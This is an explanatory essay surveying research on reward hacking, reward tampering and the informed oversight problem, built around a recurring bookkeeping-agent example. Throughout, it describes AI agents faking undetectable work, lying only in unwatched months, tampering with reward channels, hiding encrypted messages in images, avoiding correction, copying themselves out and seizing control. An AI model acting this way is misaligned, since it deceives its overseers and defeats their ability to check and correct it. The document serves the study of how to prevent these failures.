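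One reader objected that human addicts often wish they could stop, or look for a better drug, so a clever agent might end up wanting something other than to press the button. Byrnes replied that addicts have competing drives, which his recipe switches off, and that an agent that keeps learning would soon find other red buttons disappointing. Another reader cited *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay by a researcher who writes as TurnTrout. It describes an agent that gets reward for putting trash in a bin, comes to value tidying, and leaves the button alone because pressing it would change what it values. Byrnes thinks this account and his own are both correct. TurnTrout denies that an agent must end up wanting the button, while Byrnes says that programmers can make one that does if they want to. Nobody has built the kind of agent Byrnes describes, and his confidence comes largely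 from the comparison with people and animals.

### A billion dollars and a year's wait

Byrnes imagines giving the agent $100,000 and promising to press the button if he can later withdraw $1 billion from the same bank account. Before pressing it, he will wait a year after the withdrawal to check for law-breaking "or any other funny business", which he alone will define. If the agent is unsure what he would object to, it should ask in advance.

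The wait makes some hidden actions visible. If the bookkeeping firm's owner waited a year before setting the dial, a supplier's reminder about the missing invoice or a letter from the tax office might expose faked work. Byrnes notes that the owner needs competent lawyers and accountants but no special skill at overseeing AI, and that the year also gives the police and the public time to notice problems.

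A reader of another Byrnes essay, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), argued that having a person grade results loses most of the value of automation. Byrnes answered that the agent in his example does all the work, and that people can tell an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. He also suggested that if the person regrets pressing the button, the programmers could undo the changes the press made to the agent.

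Waiting a year does not reveal harm that takes longer to appear or that nobody links to the agent. For example, a copy of the agent running on a rented server might leave no trace in the accounts. Byrnes therefore assumes that the agent cannot yet brainwash him, steal the button, kidnap his children or send out copies of itself. He concedes that this is implausible for an agent that can make a billion dollars on its own, unless someone has taken strong precautions. He suggests a successful app as a more modest project.

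The wait also conflicts with Bostrom's design, in which the AI receives tokens often and cares almost entirely about the next one, so that long-term schemes would gain it little. Byrnes's proposal needs an agent that will work for a long time and then wait another year for a single button press. An agent that patient has the long horizon that Cohen and colleagues' argument depends on, and the wait gives it time to look for another way to get the button pressed.

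The operator might offer to press the button in exchange for a plan to safely align much more capable AI, so that the button has to work only until the plan is ready. Byrnes expects this to fail because the agent would be rewarded for a plan that convinces the operator, whether or not the plan works. Experts have disagreed for years about which alignment plans are any good, so outsiders have little hope of judging. Waiting would not help much either, because a plan for controlling a more capable system can't be properly tested until somebody builds that system.

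He considers having two copies of the agent debate, one proposing a plan and the other attacking it, and rewarding the more convincing copy with a button press. He finds this idea more interesting than he used to. But both copies would gain from taking over the buttons, and he expects them to cooperate to do so. He thinks persuading someone to let the agent onto the internet is easier than solving alignment and explaining the solution to a human.

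### Ratings that adjust the reward

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) are more hopeful about rewarding agents for results. They object that in RLHF an expert judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. Raters cannot reward a strategy if they don't see its merits, so human judgment limits what the agent can learn. Silver and Sutton prefer *grounded* rewards, which come from consequences. A health assistant might earn reward based on its user's resting heart rate and sleep. People's reports also count if they describe results, so a cake would be better judged by someone who has eaten it than by an expert who has read the recipe.

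No single measurement captures everything a user might ask for. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the world and puts out the reward. For a user who wants to learn Spanish, it might return exam results. In the simplest version, the network gives weights w to a set of measurements x:

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

The agent acts to increase r. Meanwhile the user reports how satisfied they are, and a slower process changes the weights to increase the reported satisfaction. Silver and Sutton call the two processes together a bi-level optimisation, and they hope a little human feedback can guide a great deal of learning from experience.

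The proposal has merits. Holmström's theorem supports using signals such as a supplier's complaint or a tax inspector's letter. The reward can also be corrected. If a fitness agent makes its user walk to exhaustion, the ratings fall and the reward gives less weight to steps. Silver and Sutton compare this to how people change the goals they set when they see someone gaming the system. They expect signs of human concern to change the reward of a paperclip-making AI before the AI uses up the Earth's resources.

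In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton present the design as one possible approach. They say that nothing guarantees perfect alignment, and accept that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said he did not want to claim "that we have the answers".

Byrnes argues that changing the weights does not help if the agent can game every possible setting. The agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or bribe whoever runs the Spanish exam. He writes that a user with 100 measurements to choose from is steering through "a 100-dimensional snake pit". In a footnote, Silver and Sutton offer another reading of their design, in which the user's feedback is the overall reward and the weighted measurements are only a means of increasing it. That reading makes the user's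 satisfaction report a reward button, and Byrnes replies that the agent could then force or alter the user to give better feedback.

A reader thought human feedback would fix the problem in these examples, because an agent early in training could not force anyone to approve of it and would learn that trying brings disapproval. Byrnes replied that a chess program may also learn early on that losing its queen is bad, but a strong one still discovers when to sacrifice it.

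The dispute is mainly about timing. Byrnes agrees that the usual method of watching an agent, switching it off when it misbehaves, changing the reward and trying again works well today and will for a while, but it fails once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it. Another reader offered what seemed the best defence of Silver's position, which is that researchers can improve the reward before agents become capable of irreversible harm. Silver and Sutton add that experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow AI self-improvement. Neither side shows whether reliable rewards or agents that can resist correction will come first. The proposal depends on the rewards coming first, but it gives developers no way to test whether they are running out of time.

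### Lies and lies that somebody catches

Byrnes's objection also applies to well-made rewards. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he compares "negative reward for lying" with "negative reward for getting caught lying". The two are the same, because the penalty arrives only when somebody catches the lie, but the first sounds like a good idea and the second like a bad one. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible behaviour and the state of the world. The owner's dial, RLHF and the network that Silver and Sutton propose are all behaviorist.

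The earlier inspection example, with 0.70 for honest work and 0.95 for undetected faking, shows how this favours selective dishonesty. Suppose the agent can tell that the owner has no means of checking one month in ten. If it fakes the books only in those months, it earns

0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.725.

Inspecting the other nine months more carefully doesn't close the gap. The agent stays honest only if it can't tell in which months it can safely be dishonest, or if training leaves it with a habit of honesty that the extra 0.025 is too small to wear away.

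Overseers might try to instil that habit with *honeypots*, which are fake opportunities to misbehave unobserved. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) compares this to punishing a prisoner for several failed escapes. If a riot later left the guards dead and the front door open, we would expect him to leave, because the punishments taught him which escapes fail but he still wants to get out. Byrnes recommends honeypots as a check, but not as a way to change what the agent wants. One objection is that "follow the rules" is a simpler lesson than "follow the rules unless nobody will know". Byrnes replies that game-playing programs already learn that Pac-Man should avoid ghosts except when they turn blue.

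Byrnes concludes from this that a powerful agent trained on such rewards would, if it could get away with it, send out a copy of itself to gather money and power. This claim goes much further than the one about small lies. Rohin Shah, whom Silver and Sutton thank for discussions of their paper, objected that training rewards actions over a limited period, so it should encourage power-seeking only when that increases reward within the period. He added that AI assistants helping the overseer need not catch everything, as long as the agent cannot systematically exploit what they miss. Byrnes answered the first objection with the example of his ten-year-old, who is pursuing a thirty-year career plan. He accepted part of the second and gave less prominence to one of his arguments, but kept his conclusion. His example shows that long-term goals can grow out of short experience, but it does not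 show that a habit of small unpunished lies will grow into a wish for power.

To address unobservable actions, Byrnes suggests a reward that depends partly on what the agent is thinking. In *Reward Function Design: a starter pack*, he gives the example of people who are afraid of a spider. Closing their eyes doesn't help, because the thought of a nearby spider is frightening too. If they felt fear only while they could see the spider, they would learn to close their eyes. He thinks human conscience works in a similar way, so that people can feel bad about a wrong nobody saw. In an artificial version, the reward function would have to read the agent's internal workings, so it could detect some hidden actions. A reader pointed out that an agent might learn to fake the internal signs too. Byrnes partly agreed, and he has no finished design.

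### Paying the agent enough to be content

Bostrom and Byrnes would keep reward scarce so that the agent will work for it. In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research instead recommends giving the AI nearly all the reward it wants, so that it has little left to fight for. Redwood compares an AI kept short of reward to a hungry dog, which obeys as long as the trainer controls the food but is less help out of the trainer's sight or near spilled food. Much of the work that people want from advanced AI, such as safety research, is also out of sight, because nobody can check it well.

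The payment does not depend on the quality of the work, apart from an optional small bonus. It does depend on conduct, because the developers withhold it if they catch the AI undermining their control. To set the amount, they offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and, for example, a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, with some neutral outcome if it loses. They adjust the payment until the AI is roughly indifferent. The gamble stands in for rebellion. If p is the AI's estimate of its chance of taking control, and c its confidence that the developers will pay, an AI with only cheap unintended wants should not rebel while

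p < 0.99c.

An AI that is 90% sure of payment would not attempt a takeover until its chance of success reached about 89%. This applies the earlier idea that giving more reward for honest work delays a takeover. The AI's confidence that it will be paid, c, accounts for Bostrom's worry about unreliable operators.

Some wants are very easy to satisfy. Redwood imagines an AI, Alex, that wants its developers to compute a training update with a reward of 1 but does not care whether anyone uses the updated model. The developers can satisfy Alex by computing the update and setting the result aside.

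A payment like this could greatly reduce how much inspection is needed. Suppose the bookkeeping agent gets 0.99 every month, plus 0.01 if the books look successful, and loses all of it if the owner catches it faking. This treats faked books like an attack on the owner's control, which is stricter than Redwood's rule. Honest work then earns 0.997 on average, while undetected faking earns 0.9995. Honest work earns more on average as long as the owner catches at least one fake in 400. In the earlier example, which had no extra penalty, the owner had to catch about one in four.

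In return, the owner gives up most of the AI's incentive to work. A perfect maximiser would still work for the last hundredth of the reward, but Redwood Research thinks a real AI might get lazier, for instance by giving up on a program that keeps failing its tests. It suggests measuring this loss before wide deployment and perhaps correcting it with a little training, though training might also leave the AI dissatisfied with payments that used to be enough. The hope is that the AI mostly wants to help and that its appetite for reward makes it cut corners. Once that appetite is satisfied, the wish to help would have more influence over what it does.

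If the AI also wants power, the same reward frees it to pursue that. Redwood gives the example of an AI whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once rewarded, it would in effect have only ambitious motives, though it would still fear losing the reward. Bostrom's AI poses the same problem after its third token. Developers would therefore need good evidence that almost all of the AI's unintended wants are easy to satisfy, which is harder to get than evidence that some of them are.

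Asking the AI may not settle the matter. Redwood's author tried a version of the procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, offering payment for an answer about the Stamp Act, a British tax on the American colonies. The model could choose between a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for a good answer, and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. It generally denied having preferences of this kind, though in one trial it reluctantly chose the donation, and the author paid it. The denials may be accurate, but an AI that wanted reward might also deny it if it expected the admission to make people trust it less. Keeping such promises even in experiments gives later AIs some reason to believe them, and Redwood adds that people may owe AIs this kind of treatment anyway. Byrnes has a similar moral worry about the button, which reminds him of getting a person addicted to a drug and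 then supplying it only in return for obedience.

Developers cannot easily satisfy everything an AI might want by paying it. An AI may want its reward to shape the model that the developers use, or may value reward only as a route to long-term power. Redwood Research does not expect payment to secure the cooperation of an AI vastly more powerful than humanity, since its chance of successfully undermining human control could exceed 99%. Even with a less powerful AI, developers will keep paying in full unless they notice it undermining their control.

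## Learning from a reward reading that may be false

When a reward does not match an agent's work, the agent keeps learning from it until developers notice the problem. An agent could instead treat each reward as a measurement that may be wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) worked out when such an agent can still learn what its overseer wants.

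In a real example from the paper, a program learning a boat-racing game found that it could score highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. In an imaginary example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. The paper treats software bugs, deceived overseers and hijacked channels as one problem because in each case the observed reward differs from the true reward.

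### One broken state

In the model, the agent moves among a finite number of situations, called *states*. Each state s has a true reward ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. A *corruption function* C turns it into the observed reward:

r̂(s) = Cₛ(ṙ(s)).

Cₛ leaves the reward unchanged in a sound state but turns every reward into 1 in the shower. The agent's *regret* is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the truth from the start.

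Suppose the bookkeeping agent can settle on any of five methods for closing the month, one of which happens to jam the owner's dial at 1. The table uses invented numbers to show how often each of three learners settles on each method.

| How the agent closes the month | True reward | Observed reward | Maximiser | Decoupled learner | Quantiliser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every entry | 0.9 | 0.9 | never | always | 1 in 4 |
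| Checks large entries | 0.8 | 0.8 | never | never | 1 in 4 |
| Checks a sample | 0.7 | 0.7 | never | never | 1 in 4 |
| Checks nothing | 0.3 | 0.3 | never | never | never |
| Sends a file that jams the dial | 0 | 1 | always | never | 1 in 4 |
| **Average true reward earned** | | | **0** | **0.9** | **0.6** |

The maximiser, which could be AIXI or a much simpler program, tries all five methods and stays with the jammed dial. The other two agents do better only because they make assumptions about what can go wrong. Everitt and colleagues proved that without such assumptions, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent (a "no free lunch" theorem).

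The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. In the mirrored world, every true reward r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption function undoes this flip before applying the original corruption. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it collects true reward G over t rounds in the first world, it collects t − G in the second. Let M and m be the most and the least that any agent could collect in the first world. The agent's regret is then M − G in the first world and G − m in the second. These add up to M − m, so in at least one world the regret is at least half of M − m, the largest regret possible.

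The mirrored world is far-fetched, since it would need an owner who hates accurate books and a dial that reverses every setting. The theorem is useful in practice because it makes designers state which corruptions they are ruling out. Everitt and colleagues assume that designers can guarantee some states are safe, such as those where the agent is back in the lab, and that at most q of the other states are corrupt.

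Even that is not enough for an agent that merely treats the reward as evidence. Such an agent does not want to tamper with the reward reading, but after visiting every state it must still prefer one based on the readings. The paper constructs cases in which a second world, with at most two corrupt states, gives the same readings but makes the preferred state the worst. With 100 risky states, the agent can lose 99% of the available reward.

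### Asking about a state from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing it observes elsewhere can show that the jammed dial's reading is wrong. *Decoupled feedback* lets the agent learn one state's reward while it is in another. For instance, during an ordinary month, the owner might tell the agent what they would think of a file that jams the dial.

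The agent can then learn the true reward of every state if, for each one, it can get a reading from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, at most q readings can be wrong, so the agent accepts the majority value. If one state is broken, readings from three different states are enough. In the table, the agent can get a reading for the jamming file from all five states. Four readings are 0 and one is 1, so it concludes that the true reward is 0.

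Everitt and colleagues suggest getting such feedback from careful human evaluations in the lab or from stories about good and bad conduct. Watching a person act is less reliable because each action mostly reveals the value of states close to the current one.

Decoupling corrects faults that depend on where the agent is when it gets the reading, but it does not help if the owner cannot tell faked books from honest ones. That owner would give the same wrong answer whatever state the agent was in, so the readings would all agree. The paper acknowledges that handling mistaken human evaluations requires different assumptions.

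Random errors are much easier to handle. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) points out that if a fixed reward is sometimes misreported at random, the median of many readings recovers it exactly. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) also allows for random errors in the agent's reading of its own state, a problem the 2017 paper left open. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), randomly reversing the pass-or-fail scores of a group of answers less than half the time leaves the average direction of learning unchanged. Taking the median would not correct the jammed dial, because it falsely reads 1 every time.

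### Choosing at random among good states

When nobody can supply decoupled feedback, *quantilisation* offers some protection. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2016 as a way to limit how hard an agent optimises. The agent sets a threshold δ, finds all the states whose observed reward is at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. In the table, the threshold is 0.7, so the agent chooses among four methods, three of which are sound.

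Everitt and colleagues prove a guarantee for environments where high rewards are common. Out of N states, at least (1 − δ)N then pass the threshold, and at most q of those are corrupt. The average true reward is therefore at least

δ · (1 − q / ((1 − δ)N)).

The best threshold is 1 − √(q/N), which limits regret to 1 − (1 − √(q/N))² per round. If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the agent loses at most about 6% of the maximum reward, but this limit rises to 69% if one in five is corrupt.

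Random choice helps because a reward maximiser is drawn to the corrupt states. But the agent has to randomise over states, not actions. If many actions lead to a corrupt state and only one leads to an uncorrupted state, an agent that sometimes acts at random will mostly end up in the corrupt one.

The paper tested this on a small grid with one broken tile, which reported 1 but was worth 0, and one, two or four good tiles worth 0.9 each. All other tiles were worth 0.1. After a million steps, a standard learner observed a reward of about 0.92 per step, but its true reward was 0.03 or less. With four good tiles, quantilisers earned between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. That is close to the 0.72 expected from choosing uniformly at random among the four good tiles and the broken one.

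With one good tile, a fair draw would give 0.45, but the quantilisers earned 0.38, 0.13 and 0.05. The quantiliser using the threshold that the theorem recommends earned the least, but high rewards were too rare in this environment for the theorem to apply. The averages also do not show the risk in a single run, where an agent that draws the broken tile stays there.

Quantilisation therefore depends on good states outnumbering corrupt ones. That is plausible for the boat race, where circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so an agent could accept a slightly lower score and choose among many honest ways to race. It is less plausible for bookkeeping. If an agent can invent a hundred convincing fakes for every honest set of books, picking at random from the convincing sets will nearly always produce a fake.

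Language-model developers face a similar trade-off with *best-of-n* selection, in which a model writes n answers and a reward model, a program trained to predict ratings, picks the one it scores highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that true reward eventually falls as n grows, and that "hedging", or selecting less aggressively, can keep it near its peak. The experiments used a second reward model as the true reward, which an overseer would not have. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of unusual answers, on the grounds that the reward model is least reliable on them.

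### Tracing the incentive to tamper

The corruption function in the 2017 model is fixed, so an agent can seek out states where the reward is already corrupted but cannot corrupt the reward in other states. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), a revision of a 2019 paper, studies agents that can alter the reward process itself. It uses *causal influence diagrams*, in which squares are the agent's actions, diamonds are the rewards it maximises, circles are everything else, and arrows show what can affect what. An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from an action to a reward, though such a path does not prove that the agent has an incentive to influence it.

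Let S be the state of the world, such as the books, and Θ the reward function in force. Two paths lead from the agent's first action to its next reward:

action₁ → S₂ → reward₂

action₁ → Θ₂ → reward₂

The agent could get a higher reward by producing better books or by changing how the books are scored. It could change the scoring by editing the code or by influencing the person whose feedback updates it.

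As a remedy, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 that the agent judge each plan by the reward function in force when it makes the plan. An agent planning at time k then maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) over future times t, instead of the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ). It can no longer gain by planning to change its reward function to one that gives higher rewards, because it scores future states with its current function.

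An agent still has an incentive to avoid correction if it considers how a new reward function would change its later actions. Those actions would usually be worse by the standard of its present reward function, so it has a reason to keep that function. The paper's alternative is an agent that plans as if its present reward function will govern all its later actions. This agent has no reason to resist a change because it ignores the effects of one when it plans.

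A small grid game shows how different agents respond to a mistaken reward function. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, and two switches let the agent change the reward function itself. An ordinary reward maximiser does best by switching on rewards for both rocks and diamonds and collecting both. An agent that protects its current reward function leaves the switches alone but avoids the user. An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function also leaves the switches alone, but it does not avoid the user. It may still make the corrected goal harder to reach before the correction.

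These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the reward function, for example, the agent may have a reason to change it to look more cooperative. More importantly for overseers, judging plans by the current reward function doesn't protect against false evidence. In another version of the game, the agent covers its camera with pictures of diamonds, which is like faking a balance sheet, and the unchanged reward function counts the pictures as real diamonds.

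The paper suggests basing reward on the agent's whole history or on its beliefs about the world. An agent that has just taped a picture of a diamond to its camera won't necessarily believe it has found one. This remedy works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has done the task. The owner sees only the balance sheet, not the agent's history or beliefs.

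### Feedback that the agent can steer

If people keep giving an agent feedback while it works, the agent can try to influence what it learns about its own goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking is easy and earns a reward of 10 if it is the goal, while medicine is hard and earns 1 if it is the goal. A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

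They call this kind of learning *riggable*. It can lead to behaviour that is bad by any standard. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point, whichever career is the goal. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1, even though asking the father would score higher under both goals.

Learning is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts that the agent can discover but not change. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with instructions in an envelope. An agent told to follow what someone wrote an hour ago cannot influence the instructions, but an agent told to follow what the envelope will contain in an hour can write them itself. A third agent, told to follow what someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, gains nothing by forging the message.

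In the simulation, an ordinary learner that knew both parents would say "doctor" avoided asking and went straight for the banker's money. It expected to earn 4.9 points but earned −0.1 under the correct goal. An agent using the third kind of instruction collected the doctor's stethoscope and earned 0.9.

This protection makes the agent harder to correct. Armstrong and colleagues say that learning which people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable", so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. If the bookkeeping firm's owner decides in June to require stricter checks, an agent that follows what the owner would have wanted in its absence may ignore the change. Everitt and colleagues note in the 2021 paper that the agent still has a reason to gather information about its goal, and might do so by forcefully interrogating the user. Preventing the agent from influencing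 an instruction also does not help the owner see whether the agent has obeyed it.

### Rating an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies decoupling to actions. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other, called the *query*. The overseer takes the query's long-term consequences into account. The agent learns only from that rating and does not try to increase approval at later steps.

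Suppose honest work deserves a rating of 0.7 and tampering deserves 0.1, but tampering adds 1 to whatever rating arrives next. An agent rated on the action it has just taken receives 1.1 for tampering and 0.7 for honest work, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose the agent uses decoupled approval and tampers one time in five. Ratings then average 0.9 for queries about honest work and 0.3 for queries about tampering. Tampering raises both averages by 0.2, so the gap stays at 0.6 and the agent learns to work honestly.

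The proof holds only if tampering raises all ratings equally. But an action might raise only the ratings of queries about itself. In the same example, the agent would then learn to favor tampering once it was already tampering more than 60% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method still works if such actions are rare, but they do not prove it.

The experiment used a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two movable blocks stored the feedback given to an agent, so the agent could change its own feedback by pushing a block.

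| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, with no blocks in between | 6% | 14.8 |

Judging by the last row, about 6% of episodes involve accidental bumps, so decoupled approval removed nearly all the tampering that the agent had an incentive to do. Most of the fall from 78% came from switching to step-by-step approval, and the rest came from decoupling. The detector failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time.

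The experiment's overseer was exceptionally good because the ratings came from a network that had learned the task from the true rewards and could judge the long-term value of every action. A human overseer would have to judge actions whose results they never see. The method does let the bookkeeping firm's owner rate a proposal such as "post $400 to miscellaneous expenses", which is more useful than rating a balance sheet. But if an honest posting and a fraudulent one have the same description, the owner will give them the same rating.

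### Recent tests

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, let two small language models grade their own answers. When the grade served as the reward, one model's reward on a summarising task rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. Grades exceeded accuracy by 0.92 in that setup, and by about 0.55 when the reward came from an external score. Separating the grade from the reward removed much of the exaggeration, but it required an external score that the model could not alter.

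Limiting how much reward an agent seeks does not remove the incentive to tamper either. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents whose reward could be fully satisfied solved a task in 71 of 80 runs when they had no way to tamper, but in only 2 of 80 when a tampering action was available. This is a warning for schemes meant to keep an AI satisfied, at least where tampering is the easiest way for it to become so.

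*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts a set of grid games for language models. In one game, taking a shortcut always lowers the true score but lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. Untrained models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, which looks more like ignorance of the rule than evasion. Training on the observed reward then raised it above the true score. The largest trained model, with 14 billion parameters, reached an observed reward of about 40 and a true score of about 25. In smaller models, the true score stayed near zero or reached about 10. When prompts encouraged exploration, the models still learned to take the shortcut, but later.

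*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) reports more success on the same game with agents that were not language models. It turns the idea of judging changes by current values into a working algorithm. When an experience brings a surprising reward, the agent simulates two short training runs, one with that experience and one without. The agent scores the resulting policies by its current estimate of reward and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. On four grid games and three simulated robot tasks, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward.

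The agent first needs examples free of the behaviour it is supposed to reject. The researchers took these from a version of the shortcut game in which the supervisor was always present, so the agent learned that the shortcut lowered its reward before the supervisor was ever absent. In another game, a bucket makes every tomato look watered, so the researchers gave the agent a model of the world without that illusion for scoring its plans. The bookkeeping firm's owner would need to start with months of books known to be honest. If the owner had rewarded fakes in some of them, the agent would learn to value faking from the start, and the filter would then preserve that value.

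## Judging work when the agent knows how it was made and the overseer does not

The bookkeeping firm's owner can supply months of books known to be honest only if the owner can recognise honest books. This may be hard even for an owner who is a better accountant than the agent. In a 2016 post called "The informed oversight problem", the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that greater ability is not enough to judge an agent's work. An agent A produces a piece of work y, and an overseer B gives it a score B(y), which A learns to raise. B may be more capable than A and still miss something that A noticed while producing y, because B sees only the finished work.

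Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a page in an online reference work, gives a condition under which it is safe to let A maximise the score. Let U(y) be what the work is really worth to B. The condition is that, given everything A knows about y,

A's best estimate of B(y) = A's best estimate of U(y).

B can make many mistakes without breaking this condition, as long as A cannot predict them. The condition fails when A knows something that B would have wanted to take into account. For example, a bookkeeping agent that has just invented a $400 expense knows the balance sheet is wrong but expects it to get a good score.

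### The copied essay

Christiano gives the example of plagiarism. The agent, A, has to write an original critical analysis and has a library to draw on, but it could instead reword a good essay from the library and hand that in. A has to read only one text to do this, while the overseer, B, would have to compare the essay with every text in the library to rule it out. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the same point about a novel. Simple rewording might defeat a text search, even though anyone who saw the two novels side by side would notice the copying.

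Treating the library as an *oracle* makes the difference exact. An oracle is a black box that returns the text O(x) when given a shelf number x and can't be searched in any other way. Suppose shelf numbers are 40 bits long, so the library holds about a trillion texts. A picks one number, receives a good essay and hands it in. B's natural test is to judge the essay's quality and then look up as many shelf numbers as it can, checking for the same text. After a million lookups, B has about a one-in-a-million chance of having found the source, so the copy almost certainly passes, with a score that reflects the talent of whoever wrote the original.

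Greater intelligence doesn't help B, because only the number of lookups matters. A's entire advantage is knowing the 40 bits of x. In the earlier inspection example, the owner had to catch about 26% of fakes when there was no extra penalty. To catch that share of copies here, B would need to look up about 290 billion texts for every essay. This is a worst case, since real libraries have indexes and real overseers have plagiarism software. But the maker of a piece of work knows other facts about it without any effort, and anyone else would have to work very hard to discover them.

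The same problem arises when A is trained to imitate B rather than to please B. A common method trains a second program to tell A's work from B's and rewards A when the program mistakes A's work for B's. If B always writes original essays, A should learn to do the same. But the second program can't easily tell an original essay from a disguised copy either, so A can earn the reward by copying. Showing the program how A produced the essay would defeat the purpose, because it would reveal whose work the essay is.

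### Proving that work is good, or that it is bad

Arbital adds two examples. In the first, A fills in part of a Sudoku grid, and B wants the entries to belong to some complete solution. B can solve Sudoku puzzles too, but this one has many solutions, and most of B's don't match A's entries, so B can't tell whether A's grid can be completed. In the second, A draws cat pictures, and B wants them to contain no hidden messages. The least significant bits of an image are normally random. A can replace them with a message encrypted with a third party's *public key*, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the third party can read. B can't distinguish the encrypted bits from random ones, so it has to give a picture with a hidden message the same score as one without.

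Each example has a simplified version in which O is instead a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. In one version, B wants a string that equals O(111x) for some x. In the other, B wants a string that does not equal O(111x) for any short x.

| What B wants | What A could reveal | What this would prove |
|---|---|---|
| Entries from a complete Sudoku solution | The full grid | The work is good |
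| A string equal to O(111x) for some x | x | The work is good |
| A cat picture with no hidden message | The message and how A encrypted it | The work is bad |
| A string not equal to O(111x) for any short x | x | The work is bad |

A comment on the Arbital page explains the difference between these cases. In the first two, A can justify its answer with a short proof, and B can easily get A to reveal that proof by rewarding only answers that come with one. In the other two, the only short proofs are proofs of guilt, which A has no reason to supply. B can't infer guilt from A's silence, because an innocent A would also have nothing to show. The plagiarised essay belongs with these cases, because A could prove copying by giving the source's shelf number but has no short way to prove originality. Bookkeeping includes both kinds of case. A receipt shows that an expense was real, but no single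 document shows that the books are complete.

B could solve the cat-picture case by making A use provably random bits, for instance by supplying them. According to Arbital, this remedy doesn't extend to very different problems. In realistic cases there are many arguments for and against a piece of work, and the question in the comment is how B can get A to provide the arguments against.

### Looking at how the agent did it

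The most direct remedy is to show B the computation that produced the work. Sometimes this is straightforward. If an image-making agent uses an attention mechanism, the part of a neural network that selects which inputs to draw on, B can see that it looked at one particular painting. But if the agent memorised the painting during training, it may not look at it while working, and B would have to understand how the agent stores what it has learned. Christiano thinks B needs to learn only which facts the agent knows, rather than understand everything it does. Even so, B may learn very little from seeing the raw computation, just as someone who watches every bit that crosses a computer network can miss an attack if they don't know what the bits will do.

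Reading the agent's reasoning also reveals a problem only if the reasoning contains something suspicious. In a later discussion of the problem, one participant described an agent whose thinking about something unrelated to its overseer happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's scoring. The agent has no plan to cheat, but training kept that line of thought because it scored well.

Another participant suggested saving versions of the agent throughout training. If the overseer finds a problem, it can look for the last sound version by repeatedly halving the range, then retrain from there. With 1,000 saved versions, this takes about ten inspections. The method assumes that the agent changes gradually and that the overseer can recognise a sound version.

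### Paying the agent to explain itself

Christiano also considered rewarding A for information that helps B judge its work. A hands in the work with an explanation and receives

B + k × Info,

where Info measures how much the explanation tells B about the work, and k sets how much that counts. The table uses invented numbers for the essay. The copy looks better than anything A could write itself, but B gives it a low score if A names the source.

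| What A hands in | B | Info | Reward at k = 0.2 | Reward at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An original essay | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A copy, source omitted | 0.9 | 0 | **0.9** | 0.9 |
| A copy, source named | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | **1.2** |

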